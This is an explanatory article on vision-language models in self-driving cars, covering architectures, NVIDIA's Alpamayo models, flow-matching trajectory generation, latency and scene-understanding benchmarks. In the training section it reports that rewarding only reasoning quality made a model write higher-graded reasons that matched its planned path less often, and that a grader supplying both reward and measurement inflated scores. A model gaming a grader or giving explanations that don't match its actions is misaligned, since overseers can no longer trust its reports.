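# Vision-language models as drivers: how they read road scenes, predict traffic and choose actions, and where they fail

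## What does a vision-language model do in a self-driving car?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Chatbots that can discuss a photograph run on these models. Since about 2023, researchers and car companies have also used them in driving to describe what a car's cameras show, predict what other road users will do, and choose how the car should move. A VLM extended to output the movement itself, as a planned path or as steering and braking commands, is called a vision-language-action model (VLA).

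Some vision-language models plan the car's whole path, some send occasional hints to faster software, and some never run in the car at all. These roles are easier to compare using one example, in which a car is travelling at 36 km/h along a residential street when a ball rolls out between two parked cars, with no child in view. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a rolling ball as its example of what reasoning could add to driving software. A system that infers that a child may be nearby can slow down before the child appears.

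### Separate modules, or one network

The older design is a chain of four modules. Perception finds and labels objects in the sensor data. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path for the ego vehicle (the car the software is driving), and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Engineers can build and test each module separately, and after a failure they have a fair chance of finding the module at fault. But a perception module tuned for detection scores may not supply what the planner needs, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Each handover between modules can also discard information that was in the raw sensor data. Errors pass from one module to the next, and Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous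 Driving* how later stages amplify noise from perception.

The modules can also each work correctly and still fail to account for a child who may follow the ball. Perception might detect a small moving object, prediction might extrapolate its path to the far kerb, and planning might calculate that the lane will be free in a second. Engineers can write rules for such cases by hand, as early research did. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites systems that stored the possibility of a child emerging from behind a stopped bus. But somebody has to anticipate and encode each case.

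End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one network that learns to turn camera images into driving actions. Guan and colleagues trace the idea back to ALVINN, an early network that turned road images into steering commands, and to PilotNet, which learned from human drivers and steered a car on real roads in 2016. These networks are usually trained by imitation, learning from recorded images to reproduce what the human driver did. Since the same junction can call for a left or a right turn, later versions also take a navigation command. Most now output a trajectory, a list of timed positions for the next few seconds, because software can check a trajectory against road edges and other cars more easily than it can check a steering angle. Many also keep maps or lists of objects inside the network, so "end-to-end" now means that developers train the parts together to improve the final plan.

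A network trained to imitate human drivers can drift slightly from the human's path into situations that the recordings rarely contain, where its errors compound. It also has little to imitate in rare events, such as a ball with a child behind it, if few recordings contain them. Such events belong to what researchers call the long tail, the many driving situations that are each too rare for training data to cover well. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving VLA, is motivated by the brittleness of end-to-end driving where examples are sparse.

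### Why add language?

Developers train a VLM on a huge amount of text and images from the web before training it on any driving data. Some of that material presumably connects balls with children and children with streets, so the model need not learn from driving recordings that a child may follow a ball into the road. This is the main argument for using VLMs in cars. In *DriveLM*, Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023) argued that basic world knowledge learned from internet-scale data could help planning to generalise. They also valued answers in words because passengers and engineers can read them, and noted that European Union rules call for explainable systems.

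Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gives an example in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes beside it are physically clear, a car relying on geometry alone could drive past. A VLM can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

General knowledge may not lead to good driving as reliably as these examples suggest. A model may connect balls with children in text but still misjudge how far away the ball is, or finish its answer too late. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that VLMs reason well about the meaning of a scene, but that a VLM working alone judges space too poorly and is "too slow for real-time control". Much of the disagreement over where to put a VLM in the driving system is about how far to trust it to judge distances accurately and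 respond in time.

### Early history, 2023–2024

The first trials used a general chatbot model that had not been specially prepared for driving. In autumn 2023, Wen, Yang and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4V road images and asked it about them (*On the Road with GPT-4V(ision)*, 2023). It named the weather correctly in four photographs of one junction. It misread a small, distant traffic light with a countdown, and got it right only after the researchers enlarged the light to fill much of the image. When shown a sequence in which the car overtook a scooter, it said that the scooter crossed in front and the car slowed to yield. These were selected examples, not a scored test, and the model is now three years old. Other groups were already training models on driving questions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained *DriveGPT4* on 56,000 samples of video and text. Of these, 16,000 came from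 BDD-X, a set of driving clips with human-written explanations, and ChatGPT generated the other 40,000. The model answered questions about a clip and predicted the car's next speed and turning angle. *DriveLM*, published at the end of the year, linked its questions so that answers about the objects on the road feed into questions about what those objects will do and how the car should respond. *EMMA* (2024), a research model from Waymo built on Google's Gemini, expressed planned paths, detected objects and the road layout as plain text.

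### The jobs a VLM can take

A VLM can answer questions about a scene. If a ball rolled into the lane from between parked cars, a model in the style of *DriveLM* (Sima et al.) would first identify the ball. When asked what could happen next, it would answer that a child may run after the ball. When asked what the car should do, it would answer that the car should slow down and be ready to stop. *DriveLM* puts earlier questions and answers into the prompt for later ones, so a mistake about the ball can make all the later answers wrong. These answers serve passengers and engineers, and researchers use them heavily for training and testing, but they don't move a car by themselves.

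As an adviser, the VLM passes its conclusion to a separate planner. PR-Reasoner, the method of Liu and colleagues, shows what such advice can contain. The model takes five frames from the last two seconds and produces five pieces of text in order. For the ball they might run as follows:

- Scene: a narrow residential street with parked cars on both sides.
- Visible precursor: a ball rolling into the lane from the right.
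- Potential risk: a child, still hidden by the parked cars, may follow it.
- Driving suggestion: reduce speed early and prepare to stop.
- High-level action: slow down, keep lane.

The driving system then has to turn "slow down, keep lane" into a path. The advice gives the system more time to react. In the 523 scenarios that Liu and colleagues collected, the median gap between the first usable cue and the moment the hazard became visible was 1.63 seconds. On a residential street, a car travelling at 36 km/h covers about 16 metres in that time.

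Waymo's cars combine this kind of advice with a quicker route from sensors to action. A fast module fuses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), while a slower VLM processes the camera images. A further network uses both outputs to predict other road users' movements and generate the car's trajectory. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov explained the fast module with almost the same street scene, in which an object appears from behind a parked car: "Milliseconds really matter." In such a system, the VLM might suggest that a child could follow the ball, and the fast module would respond if one appeared. The system still depends on sound advice, and Hu and colleagues warn that a wrong or ambiguous instruction can pass straight into the planner.

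A VLM can also produce the trajectory itself. *EMMA* writes the coordinates as text. *Alpamayo-R1* generates a written reason and then 64 future positions, ten for each second. In the ball example, the reason might read "slow down because a ball has entered the lane and a child may follow", and the positions would get closer together as the car brakes. NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to plan in road tests, about one metre of travel at 36 km/h. This seems to conflict with Waymo's view that VLMs are too slow. The difference is probably partly due to design, since *Alpamayo-R1* has a separate, fast component for the final trajectory and doesn't have to write out every coordinate as text.

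Other VLMs work outside the car, where speed matters much less. Some label recorded clips with notes that a human annotator would otherwise write, such as "the driver brakes because a ball has entered the road". Liu and colleagues had experts summarise the risk in each scenario. One model then drafted the detailed annotations, another checked them against the video, and a third merged the corrections. Experts audited a tenth of the results and sent 3.8% of that sample back for re-annotation.

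A VLM can also act as a teacher. Hu and colleagues describe systems in which a large VLM writes justifications and behaviour labels for training clips, and a small driving network learns to match them. The car then runs only the small network. If a ball rolls into the road, the VLM produces no output, and its influence shows only in whether the small network slows the car. Running only the small network saves computing time, but the system may lose the readable explanation, and the small network may not learn some of the VLM's rarer knowledge.

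The remaining job is to judge how well the car drove. Waymo uses a system it calls the Critic to review simulated and real drives and flag undesirable behaviour, even uncomfortable braking. If the car had passed the ball without slowing from 36 km/h, a good critic would flag the clip even if nobody had followed the ball. Waymo says that without such a critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But it also says the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model, so a blind spot in that model could appear in all three. Waymo also relies on human experts, who should catch some of these shared errors.

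### How developers test the driving

In an open-loop test, the model receives images from a recorded drive and proposes a trajectory, and a program compares it with what the human driver did. The proposal doesn't affect the next image, which also comes from the recording. If the model plans to swerve around the ball but the human driver braked, the next frame still shows the view from the braking car.

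In a closed-loop test, the model's choices move the car and so change what the model sees next. Most of these tests run in a simulator, where other road users may also react to the car. If the model fails to slow for a ball in the road, a simulated child may be directly in front of the car a second later. Scores typically go up for completing the route and down for collisions and traffic offences.

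Four resources recur in this research:

- nuScenes is a set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, with six cameras around the car as well as lidar and radar.
- BDD100K holds 100,000 driving videos from across the United States, in varied weather and light.
- nuPlan combines long real-world drives and detailed maps with a simulator for closed-loop tests of planning.
- CARLA is a driving simulator in which a model can follow whole routes and meet staged hazards.

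Open-loop results usually come as two distances in metres. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the proposed and the recorded positions, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last position. Researchers grade predictions of other road users' paths in the same way. With proposed positions $(\hat{x}_t, \hat{y}_t)$, recorded positions $(x_t, y_t)$ and $T$ points in time:

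$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{(\hat{x}_t - x_t)^2 + (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2}$$

$$\text{FDE} = \sqrt{(\hat{x}_T - x_T)^2 + (\hat{y}_T - y_T)^2}$$

In this invented example of the ball scene, $x$ is metres ahead and $y$ is metres to the left. The human driver brakes, and after one, two and three seconds the car is at (8, 0), (13, 0) and (15, 0). The model proposes to steer around the ball, through (8, 0), (13, 1) and (19, 3). Its positions are 0, 1 and 5 metres from the driver's, so the ADE is (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2 metres and the FDE is 5 metres. Another model brakes too gently and goes straight, through (8, 0), (14, 0) and (19, 0). Its ADE is about 1.7 metres and its FDE is 4 metres, so it scores better on both measures, even if a child has just stepped into the lane 18 metres ahead and its path would hit them.

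## How does the model get from camera images to a steering decision?

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* is a good model to follow from start to finish because NVIDIA has described its design in detail and released a version, called Alpamayo 1. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the released code and times each step. Camera images and the car's recent motion go into a VLM, which writes a short statement of what the car should do and why. A second network then produces a series of accelerations and turns, which a few lines of arithmetic convert into positions on the road.

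### Turning the scene into tokens

A language model works on tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. To turn an image into tokens, *Alpamayo-R1* divides it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each square. It then halves the resolution in both directions, so one token covers 28 by 28 pixels. An image 448 pixels wide and 280 high becomes 16 × 10 = 160 tokens. A distant ball ten pixels across fills about a tenth of the area covered by one token.

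One image can't show whether the ball is rolling or lying still, so Alpamayo 1 receives the four latest images, a tenth of a second apart, from each of four cameras (front, front zoom, left and right). At 160 tokens each, those 16 images would use 2,560 tokens. Each extra camera adds more, and self-driving cars often carry six to ten, so NVIDIA also tried encoders that compress several images together. With one encoder, Flex, the model needed only 8 tokens per image, and its path error was 2% lower than without compression. Most of the 160 tokens seem to add little on an average drive, but average error is weak evidence about the rare drives where a distant ball matters.

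The model also receives the ego state, meaning the car's own recent motion. In Alpamayo 1, this is 16 past positions and headings from the last 1.6 seconds, which the software also turns into tokens. The ego state helps the model plan, but it can interfere with training. In most recordings the car roughly keeps its current speed, so a network can score well by continuing the recent motion and barely using the images. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which presents a small driving network and its full training recipe, describes how this makes the car brake too late when the one ahead slows down. To prevent this, KE:SAI withholds the speed until the network has learned to find objects and road areas in the images.

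### Writing the reason

The VLM processes all of these tokens together and writes its reason one token at a time. NVIDIA calls this text a Chain of Causation, because it is supposed to link a driving decision to its causes. Jeon and colleagues saw texts of only 11 to 20 tokens, about enough for "slow down because a ball has rolled into the lane".

The VLM stores intermediate results for every token it has processed so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, called the key-value cache, takes up about 454 megabytes for one path. The second network, the action decoder, reads the whole cache, so it has access to the processed images and the car's past motion as well as the sentence. This access alone doesn't show how much the sentence influences the path.

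### From random numbers to a path

For each of the path's 64 steps, the action decoder produces an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the path bends.

The simplest way to train such a network would be to penalise it for how far it deviates from what the human driver did. That works badly when more than one choice is right. If half the drivers in the recordings steer left around the ball and half steer right, the network gets its lowest average penalty by going down the middle, over the ball. KE:SAI describes the same problem at forks in the road, where the averaged path runs between the lanes.

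Flow matching, the method NVIDIA uses, avoids this by training the network to turn random numbers into a plausible path in small steps. Call the human driver's recorded sequence of accelerations and curvatures $u$, and a random sequence of the same length $\epsilon$. For each training example, the software picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two sequences:

$$u_t = t\,u + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

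The network receives this mixture, the value of $t$ and the VLM's cache, and has to predict $u - \epsilon$, the direction from the random sequence to the recorded one. For example, if one number in the recorded sequence is −2 m/s² because the driver braked, and the corresponding random value is 0.5, the mixture at $t = 0.3$ is 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.25. The network should then predict −2 − 0.5 = −2.5.

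On the road, the decoder has no recorded sequence to aim for. It starts from random numbers and takes ten steps. In each step, it predicts a direction and moves a tenth of the way along it. In the example, if the prediction stayed at −2.5, each step would add −0.25, and the value would go from 0.5 to −2.

At the first step, the best prediction still points towards the average of left and right, but the random starting numbers usually lean slightly one way. With each step, a sequence that leans left looks more like the start of a left turn, so the predictions push it further left. In principle, the result is one path or the other. Different random numbers can give different paths for the same scene, and researchers use this to generate several candidates at once.

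### Why acceleration and curvature?

NVIDIA first trained the model to output positions directly, but sensor noise in the recorded positions often disrupted the training. An error of a few centimetres between two points a tenth of a second apart can look like a sudden swerve. NVIDIA now calculates a smooth series of accelerations and curvatures from each recorded path and trains the model on those. This output also suits a car better, because modest accelerations and curvatures can't produce a path that jumps a metre sideways from one point to the next, as a list of positions can.

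To get positions back, the software applies a simple model of motion at every step of $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds. With speed $v$, heading $\theta$, acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$:

$$v_{i+1} = v_i + a_i\,\Delta t$$

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \kappa_i\left(v_i\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a_i\,\Delta t^2\right)$$

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \Delta t\,\frac{v_{i+1}\cos\theta_{i+1} + v_i\cos\theta_i}{2}$$

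$$y_{i+1} = y_i + \Delta t\,\frac{v_{i+1}\sin\theta_{i+1} + v_i\sin\theta_i}{2}$$

The bracketed term in the heading equation is the distance covered during the step, so the change in heading is curvature times distance. The position equations use the average of the velocities at the start and end of the step.

Suppose that the car on the residential street, travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), brakes at −2 m/s² and bears left around the ball with a curvature of 0.02 per metre. That is the curvature of a circle with a radius of 50 metres. After the first step its speed is 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 m/s. It has covered 0.99 metres, so it has turned by 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198 radians, or 1.13 degrees. Its new position is

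$$x_1 = 0.1 \times \frac{9.8\cos 0.0198 + 10}{2} = 0.990 \text{ m}$$

$$y_1 = 0.1 \times \frac{9.8\sin 0.0198 + 0}{2} = 0.010 \text{ m}$$

With the same two inputs, the next steps are:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Heading (degrees left) | Metres ahead | Metres to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 1.13 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 2.25 | 1.959 | 0.038 |
| 0.3 | 9.4 | 3.33 | 2.908 | 0.084 |

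If the inputs stayed the same for a full second, the car would cover 9 metres and turn by about 10 degrees.

The model outputs a path rather than a steering angle, and a separate controller works out the steering, throttle and brake commands needed to follow it. In NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, this controller plans a short way ahead and corrects for how the car actually moves.

### Training in three stages

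NVIDIA starts with Cosmos-Reason, a VLM it had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about physical scenes. The first stage teaches it to drive by imitation, using data from the company's 80,000 hours of recorded driving in 25 countries. The VLM learns to write each recorded path as 128 special tokens, two for each of the 64 steps. The action decoder learns to produce the same path by flow matching. On the road, only the decoder produces the path, but the VLM learns how cars move by training on the tokens.

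NVIDIA also blocks the decoder's errors from changing the VLM during training. *英伟达博客发声*, a November 2026 article in the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, discusses a later Alpamayo model with the same arrangement and points out that if the VLM misreads a scene, training the decoder can't correct the misreading.

In the second stage, the model learns to write reasons for its decisions from 700,000 labeled video segments. NVIDIA had found that existing labels were often vague ("be cautious"), listed irrelevant details such as sunny weather, or gave a cause that appeared only later in the video. Its own annotators choose from fixed lists of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering, such as yielding or changing lanes. They may only give causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. If a driver brakes for a ball and a child appears a second later, the label can give the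 ball as a cause but not the child.

People wrote or checked only about a tenth of the labels. Models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest, and GPT-5 also graded a test set of 2,000 labels using true-or-false questions. Its grades matched human grades 92% of the time, which is reassuring, but a model may miss mistakes it tends to make itself.

Imitation alone left two faults. The model sometimes gave causes that weren't in the scene, and sometimes wrote one thing and planned another. At a stop sign, for example, it wrote that the car should stop and then move off, but planned a path that stopped and never resumed. The third stage, reinforcement learning, tackles both. The model produces several answers for the same scene, software scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The score has three parts:

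- Reasoning quality. Another AI model compares the written reason with the reference label and grades it from 0 to 5.
- Agreement. A program converts the planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and checks them against the written reason. The answer gets 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 otherwise.
- Path quality. The path scores better if it stays close to the human driver's, avoids collisions and doesn't jerk.

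NVIDIA added these rewards one by one to a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

| Training | ADE (m) | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

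In the second row, where NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, the text scored much higher, but it matched the planned path less often than before, and the path got slightly worse. A model can evidently learn to write better reasons without following them when it drives. Rewarding agreement between the text and the path fixed this, although the check for agreement is coarse and can't show that the text caused the path.

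The rise in the reasoning grade from 3.1 to 4.5 is also somewhat suspect, because the same grader supplied the reward and measured the result. NVIDIA later ran into this problem with Alpamayo 2 Super, a much larger successor. Leiphone reports that training with a standard reward raised that model's automatic grade by 13.4% but its human ratings by only 1.8%. Training with AlpaJudge, a grader that NVIDIA had calibrated against human judgements, raised the automatic grade by 10.2% and human ratings by 11.4%.

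### How much did the reasoning help?

NVIDIA reports that *Alpamayo-R1* had up to 12% better planning on hard cases, 35% fewer off-road events and 25% fewer close encounters than a version of the same model that it trained on the same clips to output only a path. This comparison is a fair way to isolate the effect of the reasoning.

The 12% comes from an open-loop test in which each model proposed six paths and NVIDIA counted only the one closest to the human driver's. With reasoning, the average error of that path over six seconds fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres on hard cases and from 0.834 to 0.794 metres, about 5%, on more ordinary clips. Those results are for 0.5-billion-parameter models that also received the route. Without the route, the gain on the ordinary clips was under 2% for that size and 7% for a 3-billion-parameter model. So reasoning seems to help most in difficult scenes,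 as NVIDIA had hoped. But a car can follow only one path, so scoring the best of six understates the error with and without reasoning.

The other two figures come from 75 difficult 20-second scenes in AlpaSim. The car left the road in 17% of them without reasoning (with a reported uncertainty of ±3 percentage points) and in 11% with it (±2), which looks like a real improvement. Close encounters fell from 4% (±3) to 3% (±2), or from roughly three scenes to two, so the 25% reduction could easily be chance.

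A model can also do well in this simulator without written reasoning. KE:SAI reports that its network finished ahead of Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in AlpaSim. The network has 68 million parameters and no language model, and it was trained in less than a day on about 1,800 hours of public driving data. About seven of those hours came from AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have helped the network adapt to the simulator's images. Even so, a developer who cares only about this score could apparently do without the VLM. The case for language has to rest on rare situations that these scenes may not contain, and on the value of a readable reason.

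### Other ways to produce an action

Waymo's EMMA writes its path as text, so it needs no separate decoder, and planning takes the same form as answering a question. This is slow because the model has to write the digits one after another. In NVIDIA's measurements, writing a path as 127 special tokens took 222 milliseconds, while flow matching took under 9. Plain digits would probably need even more tokens. The text format also allows paths that no car could follow.

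AutoVLA, from 2025, uses a codebook, a fixed list of short movements with a token for each. The model writes its reasoning and then picks movements from the list the way it picks words. One token can stand for a whole stretch of path, and the list can be limited to movements that a car can make. But the model can only combine movements on the list, and it still picks them one at a time.

NVIDIA compared flow matching with its own learned codebook, which is similar to AutoVLA's but not the same, using two models of the same size trained on the same data. The codebook model wrote each path as six tokens. Its best-of-six error was 0.681 metres, against 0.644 metres for the flow-matching model. The difference in comfort was much larger, with acceleration staying in a comfortable range on 44% of the codebook model's paths and 97% of the flow-matching model's. The flow-matching model also worked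 with accelerations and curvatures, so some of its advantage may come from those rather than from flow matching.

In ORION, another 2025 design, the VLM condenses its view of the scene into a single planning token, and a separate planner generates the path from it. This is quick because the planner doesn't have to wait for a full sentence. Jeon and colleagues object that such a compressed token is not the reasoning itself. If the VLM also writes an explanation, engineers can't rely on that explanation to show why the planner chose the path.

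DriveVLM and Senna, both from 2024, split the work between a slow VLM and a faster planner. In DriveVLM's dual version, the VLM supplies a rough path for the planner to refine, and in Senna it supplies a decision in words, such as slowing down. Waymo's cars use a related arrangement. The car can keep driving while the VLM works, so the VLM can take a second or more. But its advice is based on the scene when it started, and at 36 km/h the car travels ten metres every second.

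### How fast is it?

NVIDIA measured the 99-millisecond delay of *Alpamayo-R1* on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful workstation graphics card. Processing the images and prompt took 20 milliseconds, writing a 40-token reason took 70, and generating the path took 9. The version that wrote no reason took 29 milliseconds.

Other researchers have measured much longer delays with the released models. On a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, Jeon and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1 took about four seconds to produce one path. A car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres in that time. Six paths took 13.3 seconds, partly because the code wrote a new reason for each. They cut this to 4.1 seconds by having the model write one reason for all six paths and making the action decoder more efficient. Sharing the reason raised the error of the best of the six paths only slightly, from 0.725 to 0.743 metres.

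In November 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model meant for real cars. It has about 2 billion parameters and runs on the company's vehicle computer, DRIVE AGX Thor. According to the AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a planned path. In that time, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres. The delay is a small part of the 1.63 seconds of warning that Liu and colleagues found in their typical hazard, whereas a four-second delay would be longer than the warning itself.

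Leiphone reports that NVIDIA used Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters, to write reasons for training clips, about 3.7 million in the public data, and then trained the much smaller Edge partly on its output. Edge takes in more of the surroundings than Alpamayo 1 does. It receives 22 images from six cameras, with more past images from the two front cameras than from those at the sides and rear.

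#### Reasoning only when needed

Most driving is routine, and explaining every fraction of a second why the car is staying in its lane wastes time. Alpamayo 2 Edge can instead output a single marker that means ordinary driving, then generate the path. The cameras and action decoder still run. Writing the explanation took about 70% of *Alpamayo-R1*'s total time, so the saving is large if Edge divides its time the same way.

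Leiphone notes that NVIDIA hasn't described any separate system that decides when a scene calls for reasoning. The VLM learns when to do so from its training examples. This is a weakness, because the model has to recognise that a scene is unusual before it has reasoned about it. If it treats a ball in the road as ordinary driving, it never writes that a child might follow. The action decoder might still brake, but without the help of that reasoning.

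#### What pruning costs

Another way to speed up a model is to prune it by removing the parts that contribute least. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, tried this on Alpamayo 1.5, which has about 10 billion parameters. They ranked the model's parts by estimated importance for writing the reason and, separately, for producing the path. The two rankings largely agreed in roughly the first 21 of the VLM's 36 layers but diverged in the later ones, where a part that looked useless for one task could be important for the other.

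When 24% of the parameters were removed based only on their importance to the path, the model still planned fairly well but did much worse at answering questions about the scene. Its score on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, fell from 73.2 to 37.0, just below the 37.6 that a model gets by always answering "yes". Using only importance to the written reason gave worse results on both measures, with a LingoQA score of 30.2 and a path error that nearly doubled, from 0.842 to 1.584 metres. Keeping any part that ranked highly for either job lowered the LingoQA score only to 68.8 and raised the path error to 0.950 metres.

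They could then remove most of one type of unit from the action decoder with almost no further loss in path accuracy. In total, this version had 39% fewer parameters and needed 37% less memory. It took 978 milliseconds instead of 1,342, about a quarter less, but the error grew by about 13%. At 50 km/h the car would still travel almost 14 metres before each plan was ready, so pruning alone doesn't make a model of this size fast enough to drive by itself.

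Kim and colleagues also pruned the VLM more heavily, removing 30% of all parameters, which raised the path error to 1.237 metres and lowered the LingoQA score to 47.4. Yet this model scored higher than the full one in AlpaSim, with 0.866 against 0.750 on one set of scenes and 0.651 against 0.510 on a harder set. These conflicting results are a reason to be cautious about both kinds of measure.

### Learning from its own driving

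The reinforcement learning described so far is open-loop, so the model never has to recover from its own steering errors. To address this, Alpamayo 2 Edge also has a closed-loop training stage. The *AlpaGym* framework lets the model drive inside AlpaSim, scores the drives and trains the model on them.

NVIDIA reports that this stage improved "closed-loop driving performance" by 48.9% over the best version without it. That phrase could refer to several measures, most likely the average distance between failures. Leiphone gives the 48.9% and then reports that Edge averaged about 15.15 kilometres in AlpaSim between failures, meaning crashes it caused or times it left the road, over 875 scenes driven three times each. If the percentage refers to that distance, the earlier version averaged about 10.2 kilometres. But the article doesn't connect the two numbers, so the 48.9% shouldn't be read as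 a reduction in crashes.

In a guide to this kind of training, NVIDIA has developers build the rewards from AlpaSim's metrics. A model that is trained on those metrics and then tested in the same simulator should improve, but some of that improvement may be specific to AlpaSim.

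## How well does it recognise a road scene and judge what matters in it?

When a ball rolls out between parked cars, a model has to name the ball, locate it in the lane about 16 metres ahead, judge that it matters more than the parked cars, and choose an action such as slowing down. It can fail at any of these steps, and the action may not show which one. For example, a model may brake even though it mistook the ball for a plastic bag, or fail to brake after describing the ball correctly.

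### Naming what is there

*Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLADBench, a set of about 12,000 questions. The questions cover 2,000 still scenes and 3,000 moving ones, picked by hand from 12 public datasets. Some of the 29 tasks test fixed knowledge, such as what a road sign means. Others require the model to judge what a pedestrian at the kerb intends to do, or which manoeuvre the car should make. Most questions are multiple choice, with 4 to 10 similar answers. Five annotators labelled the scenes, and two researchers checked the labels.

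Li and colleagues tested 20 models, including open models of up to 76 billion parameters, two commercial ones and several that other groups had trained on driving data. These are the results for the two with the highest overall scores:

| What the model has to do | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Read signs, traffic lights and road markings | 70.8 | 69.1 |
| Work out who has right of way | 80.6 | 79.0 |
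| Recognise light and weather | 72.0 | 68.4 |
| Recognise vehicles, people, lanes and obstacles | 56.5 | 53.8 |
| Match signs and lights to lanes or to each other | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| Work out lane speeds and permitted lane changes | 71.3 | 65.7 |
| Judge what other road users intend | 54.3 | 47.8 |
| Describe what other road users did | 50.3 | 52.6 |
| Find key objects and risks for the car | 67.3 | 65.8 |
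| Choose a manoeuvre | 47.9 | 48.0 |
| Overall | 61.0 | 58.9 |

The scores overstate how often the models answered correctly, because on most tasks 20 of the 100 points are for replying in the requested format. A model that always uses that format and gets half the answers right scores 60.

Both models did better on traffic rules and weather than on the objects in the road. In Li and colleagues' detailed results, GPT-4o scored 41 points for recognising vulnerable road users, including cyclists and people with strollers, and 49 for obstacles such as tyres and cartons. Some of these questions also ask where the object is, so the low scores combine errors in naming objects with errors in locating them.

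Models sometimes get a whole scene wrong. *RiskCueBench* (2026), a test using videos of risky situations, includes a clip in which a black car skids out of control on snow. Google's Gemini described it as a routine city junction with working traffic lights and a yellow taxi. In another clip, a car drives towards the camera on the wrong side of the road, but Gemini described an empty underground car park. These failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

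A VLADBench experiment helps separate reading a sign from working out what it applies to. Some questions about signs and lanes state the facts in words, for example that sign 3 means "straight ahead on first lane". With these facts supplied, GPT-4o's accuracy improved by a reported 43% on matching signs to lanes and 69% on lane speeds. Much of the difficulty was therefore in reading the scene. But no model reached a score of 52 on matching signs and lights overall, even though some of the questions stated the facts.

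A bigger language model didn't reliably fix this. LLaVA-Video's score rose only from 53.6 to 54.0 when its developers went from 7 to 72 billion parameters but kept the same image encoder, the part that turns pixels into tokens. Qwen2.5-VL, which has a larger encoder and adapts to the image's resolution, rose from 52.3 to 61.0. Li and colleagues suspect that a better encoder may matter more for driving than a bigger language model, but the two model families also differ in their training, so this comparison can't show whether that's true.

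Training on driving questions had a larger effect. Li and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 46.2 to 59.5, slightly above GPT-4o's, by training it on 1.4 million driving questions and 1.3 million general ones. Some of that gain may come from familiarity, because the training and test questions drew on several of the same datasets, including LingoQA. A model with narrower training, on DriveLM's questions, did better than its base model on traffic lights but worse at judging what other vehicles and pedestrians were doing.

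### Locating it

Image tokens come from a flat picture and contain no direct measurement of distance, so the model has to infer it. In a simple camera model, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ appears $h$ pixels tall:

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

Here $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With $f = 1000$, a child 1.2 metres tall at 12 metres is 100 pixels tall in the image, and so is an adult of 1.8 metres at 18 metres. To tell them apart, the model needs the person's real height or other clues, such as where their feet meet the road. It also needs the focal length, because doubling $f$ makes everything look half as far away.

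Captions from the web teach models little about distance and direction. A caption may read "a child playing in the street", but it will rarely include that the child is 12 metres away and 5 degrees to the left. Ishihara, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) argue in *STRIDE-QA* that this is why VLMs are weak at judging space, and they built a dataset to correct it. They recorded over 100 hours of driving in Tokyo with cameras and lidar, and used the lidar to help generate 16 million questions and answers with measured distances.

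The test has 5,317 questions about 409 scenes. The model receives four front-camera images covering the last 1.5 seconds, with one road user marked, and must give that road user's distance and direction. An answer passes if the distance is within 25% and the angle within 10 degrees, so for a cyclist 12 metres away, any distance between 9 and 15 metres is accepted. This is fairly generous, since at 10 metres, an error of 10 degrees moves the cyclist about 1.8 metres sideways, or half a lane.

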